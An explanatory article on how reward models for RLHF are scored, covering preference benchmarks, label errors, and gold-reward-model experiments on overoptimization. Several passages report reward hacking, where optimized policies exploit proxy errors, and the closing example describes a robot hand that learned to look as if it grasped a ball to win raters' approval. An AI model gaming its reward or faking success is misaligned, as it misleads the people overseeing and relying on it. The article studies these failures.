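# Static preference benchmarks and fixed gold rewards in evaluating reward models

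## What reward models are and what they are tested against

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers of language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of training methods that turns people's comparisons of answers into a training signal. They need a stand-in because nobody can write a formula for a good answer or pay people to read every answer a model produces in training. People can, however, say fairly reliably which of two answers is better, often when they could not have written either, and a reward model can learn to predict those judgments.

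How well a reward model predicts human preferences matters because the AI system trained with it tends to learn its mistakes too. Researchers mostly check this in one of two ways. Some score the reward model on a benchmark, a stored set of responses with preference labels collected once. Others run a simulated experiment in which a single frozen model stands in for the human. In both cases, the reference stays fixed while people and AI systems change.

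### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of them labelled as preferred. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, describes a typical way of collecting them. Annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model, picked one, and marked on a four-step scale how much better it was. Meta gathered over a million of these comparisons. The label is relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook also known as the RLHF Book, that the chosen response was only judged better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

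To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces one number for a prompt and response together. The link between these numbers and people's verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is A's share of their combined strength. The RLHF Book writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, and the formula becomes:

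P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.3 and response B a score of 1.3. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the chosen response. The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and about 1.31 if it scores 1 lower, so confident mistakes dominate the early corrections.

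Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a score of 2.3 has no meaning on its own. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, training does not force scores for different prompts onto a common scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on the AI characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes this problem in practice. Hard prompts are commonly identified by their low average scores, but in the report's data the scores often followed matters of style, such as length and the number of turns in the conversation.

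The formula also ranks all responses in a single order. If people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, it has to predict that they prefer A to C. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture on preference data, that real preferences depend on framing, can be circular when the choice is complex, and drift during and after labelling. The Bradley-Terry model is still a useful approximation, but its score depends only on the prompt and the response, so it cannot account for when a judgment was made or who made it.

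### What developers do with the score

The policy is the language model that produces the responses. Developers optimize it against the reward model in two main ways.

In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated policy then answers another batch, and the process repeats, often for thousands of batches.

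Either way, the reward model is used in a search for high scores, and the search finds mistaken high scores as readily as deserved ones. Suppose one response in sixteen has a flaw, such as a confidently invented citation, that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. A user who receives a single random response sees the flaw about 6% of the time. With best-of-16, the same reward model picks a flawed response whenever at least one of the sixteen has the flaw, which happens about 64% of the time. If the search goes on far enough, it can lead to overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

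### Why nobody runs the real test every time

The obvious way to test a reward model is to train a policy against it and have people judge the policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Each of nine reward models scored sixteen responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used its scores to build a set of preference pairs. On each set they trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using direct preference optimization, a method that learns from stored pairs. They then put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Ranking the models took six days and 12,190 votes. The researchers stopped at nine reward models because of the cost, which helps explain why such tests are rare. They also caution that the ranking holds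 for one starting model and one training method.

Best-of-n is cheaper to test, since nobody has to train a policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tried 113 reward models in best-of-n selection but only 17 in PPO. (Cost is not the whole explanation here. Their PPO runs needed a reward model that splits text into the same units as the policy, which ruled many out.)

Developers who want to compare dozens of candidates, or to check one every week, therefore need a quicker method. They usually measure how often the reward model agrees with existing labels. Lambert calls the resulting accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it stands in for the reward model's effect on a policy, and the reward model is itself a stand-in for people.

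### What counts as the truth

Any such test needs something to be right about. Evaluators have used three things.

Human votes are the most direct standard for testing a reward model. Frick and colleagues took 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people on responses from 20 models, and counted how often a reward model picked the same winner as the voter, leaving out ties. Any one vote may be careless or eccentric, so they rely on the number and variety of voters to even this out.

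The second is checkable correctness. A program can run code against its tests, compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or confirm that a reply obeys an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", an example from Malik and colleagues. The evaluator labels a response that passes as preferred to one that fails. This keeps taste out of the label but assumes, as Frick and colleagues state openly, that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That seems fair for arithmetic, but less obviously so when a long explanation with one error is compared with a bare correct answer. For a poem or a piece of advice, there may be nothing to check.

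The third is a gold reward model, a frozen model whose scores the experimenter defines as the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how real quality changes as a policy optimizes harder against a reward model. This requires a great many judgments throughout optimization, which are expensive to collect from humans. So they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. It labelled the pairs used to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then scored the policies' outputs.

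A clear advantage of a gold reward model over a stored set of votes is that it can score a response nobody has seen before. People may not agree with that score. Within the experiment, the gold score is correct by definition, so such disagreement matters only when someone applies the result to real users.

### The fixed-reference assumption

A label set and a gold reward model are both fixed references because evaluators treat them as ground truth and never update them. A good score against a fixed reference implies less than it may seem to.

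A(r; t, G, M) is the share of preference pairs that reward model r puts in the same order as raters from group G would at time t, when the responses come from the models in set M. Prompts matter too, and this notation treats them as part of the responses. A benchmark of human votes measures A(r; t₀, G₀, M₀), where t₀ is when someone collected the votes, G₀ is the group that cast them, and M₀ is the set of models whose responses they read. A developer who consults the benchmark instead wants to know A(r; now, the intended users, π), where π is the current policy.

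The fixed-reference assumption is that a reward model's score on a fixed benchmark can replace its score on today's responses. The strong form holds that the two scores are equal. The weak form holds only that they rank the candidate reward models in the same order, which is enough for someone choosing between them. If every candidate scores ten points lower on today's responses than on the benchmark, the benchmark overstates all their scores but still ranks them correctly. The weak form can fail when the change in responses lowers some candidates' scores more than others'.

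The assumption also applies to gold reward models, though less visibly. A gold model carries the t₀, G₀ and M₀ of the pairs that trained it, so the one in the experiment by Gao and colleagues represents the judgments of InstructGPT's labellers on the responses they saw at the time. Checkable correctness is least affected. A correct proof stays correct next year and for every group of readers, which nearly eliminates the dependence on t and G. The dependence on M remains because the wrong answers in the test still come from particular older models.

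G can be a problem from the start. Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert, and it is an open question whether these workers' judgments apply to the people who use the product. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would not settle that question.

Apart from this mismatch of groups, the assumption can fail in three ways, which call for different checks.

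A label is stale if people would judge the same pair differently today. The best evidence that standards change comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. For fourteen pairs of unchanged models that Chatbot Arena visitors judged in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The prompts and responses differed between the two years, but the rise in the paper's wider data persists after controlling for the kind of prompt. More importantly, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's win rate showed no trend during 2024. People changed their standards for whether an answer is good enough, but most reward model benchmarks record only which answer is better. On this evidence, "acceptable or not" labels go stale faster than "A or B" labels.

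With response staleness, the labels are still valid, but the responses come from older models and no longer resemble what the reward model has to score. Nie and colleagues report that a Meta reward model with training data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs in the September batch but only 57.2% in the October batch, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who had kept September's pairs as a permanent test would have continued to see 72.5%. The annotators' judgments probably didn't change much, because Meta kept its guidelines nearly constant and the next reward model, trained on both batches, reached 72.1% on October's pairs and 71.5% on September's. One model could hardly do well on both if the two sets of labels contradicted each other. The mix of user prompts may also have shifted between the batches, so the new responses may not explain the whole drop. Meta's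 developers had already found with *Llama 2* that the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" as the policy changes, so they collected new pairs from the latest version before each new round of tuning.

A model-shaped label depends on one of the models under comparison, through a machine judge, shared training, or influence on the human rater. Even a new label can have this problem. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues kept a label only when two language models independently agreed on whether a response was accurate, so a reward model built from one of those two models would have an advantage there. Frick and colleagues avoided machine judges for their reference labels because the judges might introduce bias.

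The three are easy to confuse because fresh data usually changes several things at once. Frick and colleagues count it as a strength of their benchmark that anyone can repeat the collection of votes later, and so capture both newer models and any change in what people prefer. This is useful if the aim is a current score. But if a reward model then does worse on the new votes than on the old ones, the raters, the responses or the prompts may have changed, and the two scores alone are not enough to determine which. To isolate label staleness, people today have to judge the old pairs with the wording unchanged.

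## How to read a reward model benchmark

How useful a benchmark score is depends on who or what decided the labels, where the responses came from, and how old both are. The main example here is RewardBench 2, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI published in 2025. Researchers still rely on it. For example, *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) tests on it and on the older benchmarks RMB and PPE, described below.

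### Scoring two items by hand

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones. The reward model scores all four separately and earns a point only if the correct response gets the highest score.

One Math prompt asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response calls it acute and scalene. The other three call it obtuse, one of them because it treats 80° as greater than 90°. Suppose a reward model gives the correct response a score of 2.1 and the others 1.4, 0.3 and 2.4. It ranks the correct response above two of the three wrong ones, but it gets no credit for this prompt, because best-of-4 selection would have shown the user a wrong answer.

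A reward model that guesses at random would score 25% on RewardBench 2 and 50% on a benchmark of pairs, so scores from the two formats are not directly comparable. One model that Malik and colleagues trained scores 88.9% on the first RewardBench, which uses pairs, and 72.6% on RewardBench 2. If it had covered the same fraction of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on both benchmarks, it would have scored about 83% on RewardBench 2. By this rough measure, the format accounts for a third of the drop and harder items account for the rest.

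The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Suppose a reward model gives red 3.1, green 2.9 and blue 2.6, and the wrong answers brown and pink 1.2 and 0.8. The Ties score combines two checks:

- **Accuracy.** Every correct answer must score above every incorrect one. Blue, the lowest correct answer, beats brown by 1.4, so the model passes.
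- **Margin.** The gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. The gap is 1.4 and the spread is 3.1 − 2.6 = 0.5, so the model passes again.

Suppose another reward model gives red 5.0, green 3.2 and blue 1.5, with the same scores for brown and pink. It passes the accuracy check but fails the margin check, because the gap is 0.3 and the spread is 3.5. A policy trained against it would gain much more reward by changing "blue" to "red" than by changing "brown" to "blue", and would probably end up answering "red" every time.

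The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Precise Instruction Following has 160 prompts and Focus has 495, so each Precise Instruction Following prompt counts about three times as much as each Focus prompt. Scores on small domains are also noisy. A score of 66% on 160 prompts has a margin of error of about 7 points.

### Who decided each label

About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased user queries from WildChat, which collects chatbot conversations with users' consent. Most of the responses come from a pool of 20 language models. The source of the labels varies by domain.

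In Factuality (475 prompts), GPT-4o labeled responses accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items where the two models disagreed. People only spot-checked the result. Some of the wrong responses contain natural mistakes, while others come from models told to insert subtle errors. The natural mistakes were harder for reward models to detect, which suggests that planted errors make a test too easy.

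In Precise Instruction Following, programs called verifier functions check whether a response obeys a constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. All four responses to a prompt come from the same model, to keep their general quality similar. Malik and colleagues removed constraints that would ruin any answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, and checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not made the correct response worse.

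For Math (183 prompts), several models answered each question five times, and the most common answer became the reference. A small language model graded the responses against this reference. The researchers then checked every item by hand, because even strong models made grading errors.

The Safety labels (450 prompts) come from written rubrics about when a model should decline a request, which GPT-4o applied. One response in each item declines and three comply. Malik and colleagues write that they checked all of these by hand, but Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, put the share at roughly half. (Land also worked on RewardBench 2.)

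In Focus, a language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and responses to the rewritten version count as incorrect because they answer a different question. For a prompt about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one of the incorrect responses discusses the bomb's environmental effects. The researchers checked the method, but nobody judged the individual responses.

They wrote the 102 Ties prompts themselves, with help from AI models.

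### How the other benchmarks differ

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. It has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, plus some older test sets that count for half as much. Many of the chat labels were assigned by assuming that the model with the better reputation wrote the better response. In the easiest subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred responses and the much weaker Alpaca 7B wrote the rejected ones. These average 2,283 and 646 characters respectively, according to the leaderboard's documentation, so always picking the longer response would do well there. GPT-4's ratings decided some of the harder chat labels, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) criticizes this for favoring reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The leaderboard's maintainers have since frozen it and warned that many top models had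 trained on contaminated data.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed the difference between strong and weak writers by having GPT-4o write nearly all the responses, correct and incorrect. For chat prompts, they inserted a factual error into a correct response, and human annotators confirmed the error. Unit tests determine the labels for code, and known answers determine them for math. For safety, the label depends on whether the prompt is harmful or only sounds alarming.

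In one example of why subtle errors matter, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

To measure how much style affects a reward model's scores, Liu and colleagues rewrote each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine results per prompt. The Easy score averages the three comparisons in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, Normal the three in which the styles match, and Hard the three in which the incorrect response is more elaborate. Skywork reward models, among the best at the time, reached 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing.

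*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model's ratings to label which responses are better. The researchers collected responses from 14 models to about 3,200 real prompts. GPT-4 Turbo listed five features that a good response to each prompt should have, then rated every response on a five-point scale. The researchers paired responses with different ratings, which gave more than 18,000 pairs. They also made lists in which a reward model must rank one good response above several worse ones.

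On a sample of RMB's pairs, human annotators agreed with 75.4% of GPT-4 Turbo's helpfulness labels and 78.0% of its harmlessness labels. A reward model that perfectly reproduced those annotators' verdicts would score only about 75% on helpfulness, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the judge, scored 83.8%. Above the mid-seventies, a higher RMB score probably reflects agreement with GPT-4 Turbo more than with people.

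One half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, consists of Chatbot Arena votes. PPE measures how often a reward model agrees with individual votes. It also ranks the 20 response models by the reward model's scores and compares this with the ranking from human votes. A reward model can do well on the ranking and badly on individual votes if its mistakes average out.

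The other half tests correctness on 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from a single model. Frick and colleagues left out most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. They plot how often the reward model's top choice is correct as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. A downward turn in the curve is a sign of overoptimization. The models made the mistakes in these responses naturally, unlike the planted errors in RM-Bench.

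Readers can narrow down when a benchmark's newest material was produced from the version names of its models, which set the earliest possible date, and the benchmark's publication date, which sets the latest.

| Benchmark | Items | What decides the label | Newest model used | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Model rankings, GPT-4 ratings, known bugs and errors, researchers' checks | GPT-4 Turbo (late 2023) | March 2024 |
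| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Planted errors, unit tests, known answers, type of safety prompt | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | October 2024 |
| RMB | Over 18,000 pairs, plus lists | GPT-4 Turbo's ratings | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) | October 2024 |
| PPE, votes | 16,038 pairs | Chatbot Arena visitors | Qwen2 72B (June 2024) | October 2024 |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts, 32 responses each | Known answers and programs | GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | October 2024 |
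| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Depends on the domain | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), for labels only | June 2025 |

The models that wrote the responses in these benchmarks all date from before 2025. By the end of 2026, a developer who uses any of these benchmarks will be testing a reward model on text from models at least two years old, even if the labels are sound.

### Which labels could change

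Some labels are much more likely than others to become wrong when people's preferences change. Labels that can be checked, such as mathematics answers, unit-test results and the emoji rule, are the least at risk, and any errors in them were there from the start.

Factuality labels are slightly more open to dispute, since some facts change and people differ on which errors matter. Focus labels depend on how strictly readers want an answer to keep to the question. In one item about dyes in brain MRI scans, the "correct" response keeps to the brain but contains medical errors, while a rejected one is accurate but drifts to liver imaging. Land and Bikel consider either choice defensible.

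Safety labels are much more open to dispute and change because they reflect a policy. One RewardBench 2 prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the response labeled correct is a refusal. Someone who thinks adults may take that risk would choose differently, and a company could revise its rules next year. Malik and colleagues tried to limit this problem by excluding debated categories, including requests that treat the model as a person.

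Judgments of style and overall quality are the most exposed to differences in taste. These include the PPE votes and all of RMB. RM-Bench's Hard comparisons have a factual basis, but they also depend on taste because they assume that a terse correct answer is better than a detailed answer with one error, and people can differ on how much detail should count.

Exposure is a reason to recheck a label, but it does not show that people's verdict has changed.

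### What correctness tests leave out

Malik and colleagues based their benchmark on correctness rather than votes because votes are subjective, and developers who optimize for a benchmark end up targeting its preferences. They argue that using right and wrong answers avoids favouring one group's tastes.

Most of RewardBench 2 cannot measure whether a reward model scores a clear explanation higher than an unclear one when both are accurate.

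Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on PPE's correctness half and 0.89 with scores on its human votes. The two kinds of test look nearly interchangeable partly because three of the 17 were poor models, which the researchers had trained on reversed labels for contrast. Almost any test would put these models last, and one scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2. Without them, the correlations calculated from the published scores are about 0.81 for correctness and 0.46 for votes.

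The second figure is imprecise because it is based on 14 models whose vote scores are all between 59.5% and 63.5%. Still, someone choosing among competent reward models should not assume that the best one on correctness is also the best at predicting votes.

### Wrong and disputed labels

Land and Bikel ran the largest audit of these benchmarks. They collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 and looked for items on which stronger models agreed with the label less often than weaker ones. Their tool is item response theory, a method from educational testing. The chance that a model of ability θ agrees with the label on an item is:

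P(agree) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, c is the agreement rate of very weak models, and d is the agreement rate that very strong models approach. For a sound label, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the item if the second version fit the answers better.

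They flagged 5% of all items, but the rate varied widely:

- **RewardBench:** 13% in Chat, 10% in Chat Hard, 4% in Safety and under 1% in Reasoning.
- **RewardBench 2:** 21% in Precise Instruction Following and between 7% and 10% in Factuality, Math, Safety and Focus.
- **RM-Bench:** 32% in the Hard chat comparisons, against 3% in Hard math and 5% in Hard safety.

The high rate for Precise Instruction Following is striking because programs decide those labels. A program can confirm that a response obeys a constraint, but not that it is the better response. In RM-Bench's chat items, the flagged labels often result from the concise style. One "correct" response to a request for a program only restates the request in a sentence, while the rejected response contains working code. RM-Bench counts a preference for the code as style bias. Such labels account for part of the poor results on Hard,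 though probably not most of them. Land and Bikel flagged about 13% of Hard items, averaged over the four domains. Even if every flagged label were wrong and the Skywork models had lost a point on each, correcting them would raise the 46.6% score only to about 60%.

A flag does not prove that a label is wrong. The method assumes that stronger models are more often right, which fails when they share a mistake or a taste. Land and Bikel also ran it on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with expert-checked answers, and it flagged 6 of 165. To estimate how many flags were justified, they used another language model, GPT-5.4, which judged 81% of the flagged items mislabelled or a matter of taste. They read all of the more strongly flagged items themselves. Some of the errors they found are beyond dispute, such as a RewardBench pair in which the preferred response claims that women are expected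 to lead business meetings in Japan.

Human checks of RewardBench's labels have given conflicting results. Zhou and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with only 74.8% of the helpfulness labels, and 72.4% in Chat Hard. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), senior PhD students rechecked 50 items that top models often got wrong, and their majority verdict matched the label on 98%. With only 50 items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, but not the 25% disagreement that Zhou and colleagues found. The majority vote may explain some of the difference, since it smooths out individual disagreement.

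The choice of auditor matters just as much when the auditors are language models. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of Anthropic's HH-RLHF test set, part of which RewardBench includes among its older test sets. Of 450 suspicious pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 to be mislabelled. With two more language models as judges, at least two of the three confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. A reported error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule for counting an error.

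### High scores and metric capture

The highest average score that Malik and colleagues report on RewardBench 2 is 84.1%, by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Its category scores range from 66.3% in Precise Instruction Following to 98.4% in Focus. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, is fifth with an average of 79.5%, but it has the best Math score among the leading models, at 89.8%. The average is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reward model for mathematics.

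The 98.4% is also somewhat suspect. At that score, the Skywork model disagreed with about 8 of the 495 Focus labels. Land and Bikel flagged 42 labels in that domain, so the model must have agreed with at least 34 of them. Either most of those flags are mistaken, or the model has learned to reproduce questionable labels. Across all the preference benchmarks in the audit, the model agreed with 78% of the more strongly flagged labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel say the cause may be leaked test data or tuning to the benchmark, but they cannot tell which because Skywork has not released the training data.

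Malik and colleagues suspect that something similar happened to the first RewardBench. They compared reward models' old and new scores and found that the two agreed less for outside developers' models than for their own. Outside developers had been competing on the RewardBench leaderboard since 2024, whereas Malik and colleagues had tuned their own models for other purposes. They read the difference as a sign of possible metric capture, in which developers select and tune models by a benchmark until its score no longer tracks the quality it was meant to measure.

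The outside models' old and new scores may agree less closely for reasons other than tuning to the benchmark. The outside models have many different designs, while the researchers' own models share a few base models and two collections of training data, so their scores would be expected to agree more closely. The deliberately bad models also inflate the agreement. Among the 17 models in the published table, the correlation between old and new scores is 0.97, but it falls to about 0.90 without the three trained on reversed labels. A better test would compare outside models released before the first RewardBench with those released after it, because nobody could have tuned the earlier ones to it.

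## How to run an overoptimization experiment with a gold reward model

A benchmark tests a reward model on stored responses. In an overoptimization experiment, researchers instead optimize a policy against the reward model and track how good the policy's responses really are as optimization increases.

Nearly all overoptimization experiments follow Gao and colleagues in using a frozen gold reward model in place of people. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that training a small reward model to imitate a much larger one simulates the situation developers face when they train a large reward model to imitate people.

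### The procedure

Gao and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human-written demonstrations to get a starting policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters.
2. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold and froze it.
3. The starting policy answered each prompt twice, the gold scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one became the preferred one. This gave 100,000 preference pairs, of which they kept back 10% to test the proxies.
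4. On the other 90,000 pairs they trained proxy reward models of various sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
5. They optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, with best-of-n or PPO. The gold had no influence on this step.
6. At many points along the way they recorded the average proxy score and the average gold score, and plotted both against the KL distance from the starting policy.

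The labels in step 3 are deterministic. The answer that the gold reward model scores higher is always labeled as preferred, whether the scores are 1.31 and 1.30 or 3 and 0. The researchers also tried sampling each label with probabilities based on its scores, but the results were noisier.

Only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so the raw scores of two models can't be compared. The researchers shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's average was 0, and rescaled the gold model's scores to a variance of 1. They also rescaled the proxy models' scores, because labels that don't show how close a decision was give a proxy the wrong degree of confidence.

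KL distance is easy to get for best-of-n, where it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula uses the natural logarithm, so the KL distance is in nats. Best-of-16 is 1.8 nats from the starting policy and best-of-1,000 is 5.9. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so the distance has to be estimated. The obvious method is to sample responses from the optimized policy and average the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its original one. This average is noisy and can be negative, even though the true KL distance cannot. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, average half the square of that logarithm instead.

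Drawing a new set of responses for every value of n in best-of-n would waste most of the computation. Both teams instead draw one large set of N responses per prompt and calculate the average best-of-n result over all subsets of size n. If the responses are ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, the one in position i has the highest proxy score in a random subset with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N.

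Suppose there are four responses, with gold scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3 in order of rising proxy score. The response with the highest proxy score is therefore a poor one. With n = 1, the expected gold score is the plain average, 0.43. With n = 2, the last three responses are selected with probabilities 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives 0.52. With n = 3 the expected gold score is 0.45, and with n = 4 the last response is always selected, which gives 0.30. As n grows, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score only rises, which is overoptimization.

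### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold score R, with d standing for the square root of the KL distance:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

In both formulas, *a* describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and *b* describes how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. For best-of-n, both change with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the researchers found that a single value of *a* works for proxies of every size, so only *b* changes.

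For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, where it is a²/4b. At twice that distance, the gold score has fallen back to its starting value. (A caption in the paper calls a/2b the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Take a = 1 and b = 0.2 as an illustration. The peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL distance of 6.25 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives an n of about 1,400. The rest of the curve looks like this:

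| n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 2.90 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Best-of-16 achieves 79% of the possible gain. The gold score declines slowly after its peak, losing only 7% between 1,400 and 60,000 samples. It would not return to zero until 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion samples per prompt. An experimenter who stops at a few hundred samples can easily conclude that a proxy is safe when the search has not gone far enough to show the decline.

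For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which reaches zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b times d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, and returns to zero at d = 12.2, or about 148 nats. This example uses a different b because the coefficients of the two formulas are not comparable. With b = 0.2, the peak would be near 3,000 nats.

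KL distances are not comparable between best-of-n and reinforcement learning with PPO. Best-of-n only picks among responses that the starting policy already produces, whereas each PPO step builds on the last, so reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement. To compare the methods, Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against the proxy score instead. The curves are then much more alike, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak gold score.

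The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

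In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization," larger proxies gave better gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size, so a few small proxies can help predict how a larger one will behave. With fewer than about 2,000 preference pairs, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL distance. Later researchers have used this result to justify small policies, which need less compute, though the comparison covered only two policy sizes.

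### Why the score falls instead of levelling off

If a proxy's score were simply the gold score plus random noise, harder optimization would be inefficient but never harmful. Gao and colleagues prove this for bell-shaped noise that is independent of the gold score. When the proxy score rises by 1, the gold score rises on average by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, two-thirds of every proxy gain is a gain in gold score. That fraction is positive however large the noise is, so the gold score should keep rising as the proxy score rises. In the experiments the gold score falls, so this kind of noise can't fully explain the result.

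The main suspected cause of overoptimization is that optimization moves the policy's responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may have learned to reward length, and it will keep doing so even when extra words no longer help.

Later evidence supports this. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted the responses a policy produced during training by whether they contained words that were very unlikely given the proxy's training data. They paired each response with one from the starting policy and counted how often the proxy and gold reward models preferred the same one. Across three runs, the two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs when the responses resembled the training data, and on 58% to 62% when they did not. Unfamiliar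 responses also became more common as training went on.

### What a gold model buys

A gold model can judge far more responses than people could. For their largest best-of-n experiment, Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with both the proxy and the gold model, which took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. The gold model made 12.5 million judgments, about a thousand times the number of human votes behind Frick and colleagues' ranking.

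A frozen gold model also gives the same response the same score every time, so there is no retest noise, and any gap between proxy and gold is by definition the proxy's error. Anyone with the same models can repeat the measurement, but the original gold model is closed, so Coste and colleagues had to reproduce the pattern with open models.

Some researchers design the proxy's errors themselves. In a test from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the proxy score equals the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where better responses get lower proxy scores. Because the researchers knew exactly where the proxy was wrong, they could check whether their method, HedgeTune, finds the n at which the true reward peaks.

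### What it leaves out

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it measures how far the proxy departs from the labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. They mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people watching approved, so a reward model that predicted their labels perfectly would have rewarded this behavior too.

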